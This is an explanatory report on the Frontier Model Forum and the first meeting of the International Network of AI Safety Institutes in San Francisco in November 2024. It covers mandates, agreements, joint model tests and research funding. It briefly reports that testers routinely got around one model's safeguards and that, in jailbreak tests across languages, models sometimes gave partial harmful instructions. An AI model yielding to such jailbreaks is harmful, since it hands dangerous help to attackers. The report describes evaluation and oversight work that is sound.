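# The Frontier Model Forum and the First Meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco, November 2024

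## The government institutes and the company forum before the meeting

On 20 and 21 November 2024, government specialists in AI safety from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Public bodies that test advanced AI could pool their work through the Network. TIME reported that people from the AI industry, academics and civil society groups also attended. The industry's presence matters because the public bodies exist to examine AI companies' products, and most of them can do so only if the companies cooperate.

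### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that researches and tests the risks of advanced AI. "Safety" here has a fairly narrow meaning: the study of risks from systems at or beyond the current state of the art, ranging from deepfakes to help with bioterrorism. This definition comes from *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

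Institute staff research how models behave and why they fail, test particular models (preferably before the developer releases them), and write guidance for the people who build and use them. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), argued that the three kinds of work should inform one another. For example, if researchers find a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, testers can try it on the next model and the institute can advise developers on how to guard against it. By the autumn of 2024, the UK institute had built Inspect and Singapore had built Project Moonshot, both toolkits for testing large language models, and the US AISI had written guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models.

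Allen and Adamson note that it is unusual for one government body to do all three jobs. It is also unusual for a body with such a broad remit to have so little power. Of the Network's ten members, only the EU, through its AI Office, had a regulatory role. The others could test a model before release only if its developer agreed. Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to cooperate with her institute.

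The institutes were small, most with budgets of around $10 million a year. The more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, mainly technical staff. The UK institute's budget was much larger, at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, according to unnamed sources cited by CSIS. Microsoft, one of the companies whose models the institutes test, supported the CSIS study. This is little reason to doubt the budget figures, but some reason for caution about the study's more favorable judgments, such as the view that the companies' willingness to undergo testing demonstrates an understanding of the need for safety research.

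### From Bletchley Park to the Network

The UK and the US announced the first two institutes at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and followed from President Biden's executive order on AI of the same autumn. It began work in early 2024 and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in the first months of 2024, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for institutes.

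At first these bodies cooperated in pairs. The US and UK signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, the US opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on building tests together, and the UK made arrangements with Canada and France. The number of pairwise deals grows quickly as more countries join, and two institutes with a deal may still duplicate the work of a third.

The step to a wider group came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. It is a short and cautious text. The signatories commended public bodies that do research, testing "and/or" guidance, a formula loose enough to cover countries without a full institute. They listed steps they "may" take together:

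- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate";
- monitoring harms and incidents;
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or building them jointly;
- setting up shared technical resources.

The countries named no budget, leader or deadline in the Statement, and they mentioned the network only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition". The UK government was firmer in a press release that day, describing an agreement that had "committed" the countries to work together to launch one. The Statement gives companies no role, which is a little odd because much of what the institutes hoped to tell each other about models would have to come from the developers.

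The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed ten initial members in its mission statement: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list does not include Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement in May, but it does include Kenya, which had not. CSIS dates the change to a September announcement by the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, but does not explain why the membership changed.

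Not every member had an institute to send. When CSIS published its study shortly before the meeting, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set one up. France's national metrology laboratory and its computer science institute, Inria, ran an evaluation program, but the government had not designated it as an AISI. The existing institutes were in different kinds of organizations: a ministry in Britain, a university research center in Singapore, and a government-funded electronics institute in South Korea.

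In its notice of the September announcement, NIST (2024) said the purpose of the San Francisco meeting was to align on priority work areas and start sharing knowledge. It listed the participants as technical experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The notice does not mention companies, except perhaps in Raimondo's remark that the guests would be coming to the center of American digital innovation.

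### The Frontier Model Forum

Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) as a joint body in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders wrote that they hoped to "support and feed into" government initiatives, including the G7's work on AI. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul Statement. All six members also signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which committed each company to publishing a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models by February 2025.

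The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates for the organization: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers to the public, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its founders had listed another aim, supporting the use of AI on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. By August 2024 the Forum had dropped this aim from its stated mission, which made it more focused on safety and more like the government institutes.

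The information-sharing mandate took the longest to produce anything formal. In March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting, the member companies signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Governments and academics were not parties to it.

Membership depends on the definition of a frontier model, which the Forum has changed. The founders defined one as a model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excluded every model already on the market, including the founders' own. Under the current, more workable definition, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by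 some months and still belong, and the Forum says it made the definition broad on purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The applicant must also have a record on safety. This means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, having a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and supporting outside research, including third-party evaluations. The company must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

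These are real conditions, and honoring the one about delaying a release could be expensive. But the criteria require only evidence that a process exists, not that it has ever stopped anything, and they name no outside body to check.

Fees from the members pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, with programs taking 55 to 61 percent of spending and administration most of the rest. So the Forum was running on a fraction of a typical institute's budget, and about a thirtieth of the British one's. Whatever influence it had in November 2024 can hardly have come from its own spending. A likelier source is the six companies behind it, with their models, their specialists and their knowledge of what is coming next. (The AI Safety Fund, a research grant fund that the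 founders set up with philanthropic donors, has separate money.)

A board of company representatives oversees the Forum. The annual report lists the board's members as of 2025, and they may have been different at the time of the San Francisco meeting.

| Company | Joined | Board member (2025) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
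| Anthropic | Founder | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Founder | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | May 2024 | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Founder | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Founder | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

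Four of the six people with formal oversight of the Forum have job titles in policy, public affairs or something close to it, so most of them deal with governments as their day job. None has a title in safety research or model testing, though the Forum's output is largely technical. This doesn't show that the technical work is slanted, since the companies' own biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists take part in the working groups.

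In 2023 the Forum's founders promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum repeated the promise that October and again in December, in its *Year in Review* (2023). No such board appears in the Forum's 2025 annual report or its log of announcements.

### Chris Meserole and the promise not to lobby

The Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, had previously directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His background is in interpretable machine learning and computational social science. According to the Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, testified on AI-enabled surveillance, and organized an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that dealt partly with safety testing.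 The dialogue resembled what the Network would later try to do among friendlier governments.

The four founding companies announced Chris Meserole's appointment as executive director on 25 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* includes sharing knowledge with policymakers in his job. Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that he took the position because, as models grew more powerful, trusted channels would be needed to pass information from industry to the public and policymakers (*The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony). He was still executive director then, and the Forum still had the same six members. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, records no new member or director.

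The Forum set out its position on the Network in a progress update of 29 August 2024, less than three months before the San Francisco meeting. It had already joined the US AISI Consortium, a large advisory group of companies, universities and others, as a founding member. The Forum wrote that it was also committed, "where and as appropriate", to supporting the global network of institutes announced in Seoul. It did not specify whether support would mean money, staff, test methods or access to models, or who would judge what was appropriate. The commitment was thin, but the governments had not yet settled what the Network would do, and a more specific offer might have looked presumptuous.

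In the same update, the Forum said its aim with the public and policymakers was "to inform and educate, not to lobby", and it has kept to that policy since. The policy is voluntary, because the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which are free to lobby.

The Forum's promise not to lobby still allows it to advise government on questions in which its member companies have a direct stake. It filed a response to NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk on 9 September 2024, and on 3 December, twelve days after the San Francisco meeting, it sent the US AISI a comment on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Meserole opened his 2026 testimony to Congress by saying that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen the existing voluntary channels between developers and government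 instead of creating new ones, and called for clarity about when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. US disclosure law does not count testimony to Congress or comments in a public consultation as lobbying, so none of this breaks the promise.

That restraint does not apply to the Forum's members when they act in their own names. On 21 October 2024, a month before the meeting, at least four of the six members (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a letter urging Congress to give the US AISI a statutory basis by the end of the year. They were asking for a public body that would test their own models. CSIS cites the letter as a sign of industry's goodwill toward the institutes, and it may well be one.

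The Forum and the institutes overlapped more substantially in their technical work. By August 2024 the Forum had workstreams on biological risk, cyber risk, the security of the models themselves, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. In the evaluation series, Forum staff asked how much testing is enough, how much of a test's method and data to disclose, and whether to measure a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The institutes had to answer the same questions, and the answers affect developers. For example, a model that gives an attacker useful help may look alarming on an absolute measure but acceptable on a marginal one if a search engine gives nearly the same help. On 8 November, twelve days before the governments met, the Forum published its brief on what a company's safety framework should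 contain.

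## What the governments agreed in San Francisco

The members had settled most of their agreements before the meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. In its fact sheet for the meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce presented a mission statement, a statement on risk assessment, the outline of a research agenda on synthetic content and the results of a joint model test. The two days were for working sessions, where outside experts could comment and suggest next steps.

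None of the San Francisco texts imposes a legal duty on any government or company. The US AISI became the Network's first chair, but the members launched the Network before deciding on its governance, its structure or how often it would meet.

### The mission statement

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the ten members named four areas for joint work:

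- research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- testing, where they would work toward common best practices and might run joint tests or share results from national ones;
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test;
- inclusion, by sharing information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development.

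Every item begins with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can withhold a test result without breaking a promise. The loose wording is understandable, given how much the members' powers differ.

Common test methods would not be enough without the third area, a common way of interpreting the results. Two institutes could agree that a model answers 60 percent of a set of expert virology questions and still disagree about whether that makes it dangerous.

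The members did not mention companies in the mission statement. They came closest when they promised to work with the scientific community and to engage "partners, and stakeholders" around the world.

### The statement on risk assessment

The EU's AI Office coordinated the second text with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). In the Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members wrote that a risk assessment should be:

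- actionable, so that the result points to particular protective measures, for example by comparing the risk with a threshold that the assessors set in advance;
- transparent in its methods and results, as far as possible;
- comprehensive, using several methods and following a risk through to the harm it could do once people use the system;
- multistakeholder, with experts from different disciplines and people whom the system may affect;
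- iterative, with repeated assessments before and after release;
- reproducible, so that an independent evaluator can repeat the work and check it.

The members said they were "committed" to building on these six points, which is about the firmest language in any of the San Francisco texts. But they also said each member would "retain flexibility" in how it conducts, applies and adapts its assessments, so an institute could ignore one of the six without breaching anything.

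The members said assessors should consider the views of the private sector, civil society, academia and government. When assessors handle or disclose sensitive information, they should take account of "safety, privacy, and commercial considerations". Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a full account of how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent would be reckless, and developers have real trade secrets. But an embarrassing result is also a commercial consideration, and the members gave no rule for weighing a company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing.

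The members also did not specify who should carry out the assessments. A government institute could follow all six criteria, and so could a developer assessing its own model. The members probably had both in mind, because they cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul, among the work they were building on. Who does the assessment matters most for reproducibility, because outsiders can repeat an assessment only if they have access to the model, and the statement does not give anyone a right to it.

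### The research agenda on synthetic content

Synthetic content was an American priority before the meeting. In October, the US AISI had appealed to public and private funders and to researchers in NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*. In November, the Network outlined a joint agenda, and governments and philanthropic funders pledged more than $11 million toward it. Australia and Canada then led work on the full agenda, which the Network published in July 2025.

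The Network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* covers four areas. The first is the safeguards built into models and how to evaluate and improve them. The second is existing techniques for showing where content came from, such as watermarks, which are marks embedded in a text, image or recording. The third is how synthetic content spreads and affects public trust, and the fourth is which new methods could help.

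Some of the gaps they describe are large. Attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, and existing text watermarks do not survive translation into another language. Minor additional training that seems harmless can weaken a model's safeguards. Detection tools are more likely to flag an essay as AI-generated when the writer learned English as a second language.

The members note that well-resourced companies do much of the work on safeguards against AI-made sexual images of real people, rather than independent researchers. They call for more academic research, which seems right because a government can hardly judge a safeguard that only its maker has studied.

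The agenda is described as "not binding", and each member chooses its own priorities. Nine of the ten members support it. The exception is the United States, which had announced the agenda at a meeting it hosted eight months earlier.

### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the US AISI, the UK AISI and the Digital Trust Centre (the research center that serves as Singapore's AISI) also tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model made by Meta.

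Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* is a repackaged copy that its makers tried on a single workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory. An institute with enough hardware could therefore test the model without an access agreement with Meta. Developers of closed models keep their parameters to themselves, so the US AISI needed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST had announced. By choosing Llama, the three institutes also avoided the question of whether one government may show another what it has learned under such an agreement.

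They used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. The Commerce Department described the first topic as "general academic knowledge", but the benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math problems. The second, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. A model that invents an answer to one of these has produced a "closed-domain" hallucination, so called because the model is supposed to rely only on the passage. The third, MMMLU, covers fourteen languages. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the first two were probably saturated, meaning that good models score too high for the test to tell them apart. The testers accepted this because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

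| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| SQuAD2.0, worked examples in the prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SQuAD2.0, instructions | Basic | Basic | Prescriptive, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the math problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was at first 89.9 percent, 6.5 points below the US score. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets no credit, however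 good its reasoning. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 did not come from a bug. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie". Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the passage does not contain the answer, the model gets 1 for declining and 0 for anything else. So the model can lose points for being wordy as well as for making things up, and good instructions may help with both.

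The American team spent extra time tuning its instructions to this benchmark, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. The margins of error were below half a point, so chance does not explain the difference. Neither score is wrong, since the British one is closer to what the model does with little help and the American one to what it can do when skilled people write its instructions. The choice between them could matter a great deal if governments used thresholds, as they suggest in the risk statement. A regulator that required a score of 80 would have passed Llama on the American result and failed it on the other two.

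Only the US ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had written the examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

The pilot was modest, as the testers acknowledged, but it was still worth doing. Three specialist teams tested the same model on the same public questions and disagreed until they had read each other's code. They would have had more trouble with a secret test of a dangerous ability.

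### An American taskforce on the same day

On 20 November the US government separately announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to test AI's most dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department included it in the same fact sheet as the Network's agreements, but no other member of the Network belongs to it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the US AISI chaired the taskforce, and the first participants came from the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They included ten national laboratories and the National Security Agency.

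The agencies were to develop tests and run joint risk assessments in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, and conventional military capabilities. One stated purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI, an aim the other nine governments may not share.

TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month the US institute, by then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that evaluators from across the government may take part through the taskforce.

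### The later joint tests

After the Llama pilot, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second joint test and presented it in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, in the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Unlike the pilot, this test covered safety, specifically whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. It used two more open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2.

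*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Another model graded the answers, then people checked the grades, and the results used the human judgments.

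Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The testers ran most languages only once and had few human graders, so the small differences may not mean much. Vij and colleagues do not say which results belong to which model. Leaving this out fits an exercise about method, but it also protects both developers from a public comparison.

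The third test, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Singapore led a strand, run in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya, which had no institute when the Network began, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger, closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and a smaller, open-weight one about 23 percent, but does not name either model. Outside testers can often try a closed model as ordinary customers once it is on the market, but they learn nothing this way about the next model before its release.

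The tasks were different from those in the earlier test, where the best results were around 99 percent, so the lower pass rates here don't necessarily show that the agents were less safe. A "fail" also did not always mean that the agent had done something dangerous, because on some harmless tasks an agent failed if it refused or could not use the tools. The model graders were unreliable too. One model's grades differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent.

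The UK led a second strand on cybersecurity. Testers gave two open models 119 hacking and coding challenges, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings one at a time. Most of the changes made little difference to the scores, which might seem surprising after the Llama pilot. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder benchmark, yet doubling the allowance hardly helped. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. Results like this are useful to an institute with a small budget, because its staff can stop worrying about some of the settings.

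The United States is not listed as a participant in either of the later tests, although it was still a member of the Network and the cybersecurity strand used software from CAISI.

### Vancouver, San Diego, Seoul and a new name

The members left the Network's meeting schedule open in San Francisco, and later timed its meetings to coincide with summits and research conferences. After Paris, the directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of nine members at the Vancouver meeting, including the US but not Kenya.

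CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, where the members confirmed that the Network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK also became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, dates the meeting to the previous week. Some governments have since put the new name on older pages, so the change can look earlier than it was.

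The Network later dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government attributed the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. American officials were blunter about their aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members' 2024 mission statement had spoken of AI that benefits all of humanity.

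The network's technical work largely continued after it changed its name. In February 2026 the members published the points they had agreed on in San Diego. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025), lists them. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, make it repeatable, state their uncertainty and consider different languages. The members did not settle how much evaluators should publish about their methods.

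The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, with industry leaders and civil society groups present, and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for third-party evaluators and builds largely on draft guidance from NIST. Its advice echoes the lessons of the Llama pilot. It says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts to find out what a model can do at its best. They should also record each prompt change and watch for saturated benchmarks.

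The document is practical and rather narrow, dealing mostly with capability tests that software can grade. The members left out agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much models help people do harm. They also left out how to interpret results, although shared approaches to interpreting tests had been one of the four priorities in San Francisco. They plan to focus their next guidance on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

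## Companies at the meeting and the research money they helped fund

Some company staff attended the San Francisco meeting as guests, but companies signed none of the agreements there. The hosts, the US Departments of Commerce and State, had said in September that they would invite experts from industry, academia and civil society to "portions of the event" to help inform the Network's work. When the meeting opened, the Commerce Department said "leading AI developers" would join the government specialists over the two days, along with scientists from governments outside the Network.

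### Who came from industry

Hundreds of people gathered at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio park, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. Reporters mostly covered the opening session of speeches and panels on 20 November. Senators from both parties sent recorded messages, and Raimondo gave the keynote. She said the US AISI was "not a regulator" and did not want to stifle innovation, which probably pleased the company guests. Trade groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already mostly happy with her department's voluntary approach and wanted Congress to preserve the institute, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety as Trump's vow to undo* (2024).

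Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke on a panel. He was the most prominent technology executive to speak at the event, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance*. Amodei argued that safety work often improves the technology, and gave the example of research that makes models easier to explain. He warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, that terrorists could use it to make biological weapons, and that autocratic governments could use it for huge misinformation campaigns. He also called for mandatory testing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

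Earlier that week, the American and British institutes had published their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards, TIME reported. They published this unflattering result even though Anthropic was about to speak at their event.

Axios also lists IBM, Apple and Salesforce among the companies represented. None of the three belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so Anthropic is the only Forum member named in the press reports as attending. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon may well have sent people too, since they were obvious candidates for an invitation to "leading AI developers", but there seems to be no public attendee list to confirm it.

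The later technical sessions probably mattered more to the Network's work than the speeches, but the press covered them much less. According to Axios, they dealt with the difficulty of testing systems that even their creators don't fully understand. The U.S. Department of Commerce had planned to ask the experts how to put the six criteria for risk assessment into practice, and to discuss shared principles for handling synthetic content. A developer's engineers know a great deal about both questions, but their employer has a stake in the answers, since a strict testing method can delay a product. Neither the hosts nor the reporters named the people from industry who spoke in these sessions or described what they recommended.

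### Academics and civil society

The best-documented guest from outside government and industry is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who spoke on a panel on the first day. Stone's *Seth to attend Inaugural Network of AI Safety Institutes Meeting* reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar was invited. EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay* lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Daniel Privitera, who runs an AI policy non-profit, as speakers at a separate EU event on the results. That does not show that either attended the meeting itself.

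Academics and civil society groups had already been able to comment at a session that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held for the US AISI's leaders and staff on 13 September. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024) lists 15 participating organizations, none of them AI companies. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, RAND, Stanford and bodies from Senegal and South Africa.

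The participants wanted the Network to be clearer about its aims and powers. They asked the US institute to study harms that AI was already causing, such as bias in language models, as well as future threats to national security. They wanted outsiders to be able to learn how developers had used test results in the next version of a model. They warned against concentrating on a few large companies, since smaller firms and open-source developers also build AI.

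This session lets anyone compare what the academics and civil society groups asked for with what the governments later agreed to. The members promised in their risk statement to consult people from different disciplines, but they did not promise to report what developers do with test results. There is no similar public account of the companies' contributions in San Francisco. Those contributions may have been entirely technical and helpful, but outsiders cannot check.

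### Meserole and the Forum

The public record does not show whether Chris Meserole or the Forum's staff attended the meeting. The press reports do not mention them, and the Commerce Department's fact sheet does not name the Forum, even where it describes the AI Safety Fund.

The Frontier Model Forum had promised in August to support the network of institutes, so it had a reason to be interested. The Paris Peace Forum's *Chris Meserole* lists Meserole for a round table on voluntary corporate commitments on 11 November, nine days before the San Francisco meeting.

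The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, which covers the period, describes the Forum's side event at the Paris summit in February 2025 and names ten panelists, but it does not mention San Francisco. This is weak evidence that the Forum had no prominent role there, since an organization would normally want its members to know about one. Meserole's position makes an invitation plausible, but it doesn't show that he was invited or attended.

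### The British conference on company safety frameworks

Companies had a more central role at a separate conference in the San Francisco area on 21 and 22 November, which overlapped with the Network's second day. The UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, held the conference to discuss the safety frameworks that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul. The companies had less than three months left to keep that promise.

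The organizers planned an invitation-only event for about 100 people from the companies that had made the promise and from research organizations. In the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, they published the questions they had sent to the guests and said they intended to publish most of the written submissions afterward. Companies could present draft frameworks and ask for criticism.

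Some of the organizers' questions were about method, such as how evaluations can miss a risk and how to protect a model's parameters from theft. Others were about power, including who should set the thresholds for intolerable risk and why, what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only governments, and what access outside testers should have.

Companies that had promised to set their own limits were helping to discuss who should set them. Their involvement is less worrying because the frameworks were voluntary company documents, which the British could hardly have improved without talking to the people writing them. According to the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, the companies had also agreed to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not sufficiently address its risks. A public body has good reason to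 ask how they would decide that. The organizers described the guests as company experts, researchers and policy representatives. They did not list civil society groups, although the Americans had done so for their meeting.

The subject was very close to the work of the Forum, which had published its own brief on such frameworks two weeks earlier. But the organizers did not name the Forum in the call for submissions or the press release, so its role in this conference is also undocumented.

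### The $11 million

The clearest link between the Forum and the San Francisco meeting is a pledge of money. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders had helped to create, promised $1 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. It was one of six pledges that the Commerce Department announced:

| Funder | Pledge (US dollars) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million in one fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
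| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the Network's research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting synthetic content and reducing its risks |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI models |
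| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

The department gave the total only as "more than $11 million". The table adds up to about $11.3 million with one year of South Korean money, which is probably how officials reached their figure. With all four years of South Korean money, it adds up to about $16.7 million. The AI Safety Fund's share was about 9 percent of the smaller total or 6 percent of the larger one. Governments pledged more than 60 percent of either total.

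AI companies did not pay for most of this research, and their exact share is unknown because the Forum names the fund's donors without saying how much each gave. The donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Some of the $1 million presumably came from philanthropy.

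The companies' part was also easy to miss. The Commerce Department introduced the pledges as coming from government agencies and "several leading philanthropies", and mentioned only in the fifth item that AI developers had helped create one of the funds. TIME likewise wrote of government agencies and philanthropic organizations. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, more openly described the fund as independent but supported by leading AI companies, including its member Google.

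The headline figure probably also overstated the money for research on synthetic content. USAID's $3.8 million was the largest pledge for a single year, but it was for AI work in the agency's partner countries, and research on synthetic content was only part of that work. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and there seems to be no public account of whether the agency had spent any of the money before then or whether another agency took over the pledge. Without USAID's pledge, one year's pledges come to about $7.5 million.

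### What the AI Safety Fund paid for

The fund had already awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round in 2024. One project it supported, the Virology Capabilities Test, is useful to the institutes because it measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The test has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images.

The AI Safety Fund invited new proposals on 16 December 2024, less than four weeks after the San Francisco meeting. Four of the five topics in its *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) concerned AI agents, such as how to verify an agent's identity or notice when it behaves strangely. The fifth was synthetic media, where the fund wanted researchers to find out whether watermarks, signed metadata and digital fingerprints survive deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. This question matches a central concern of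 the Network's agenda. No grant could exceed $500,000, so as few as two grants on this topic could have met the fund's $1 million pledge.

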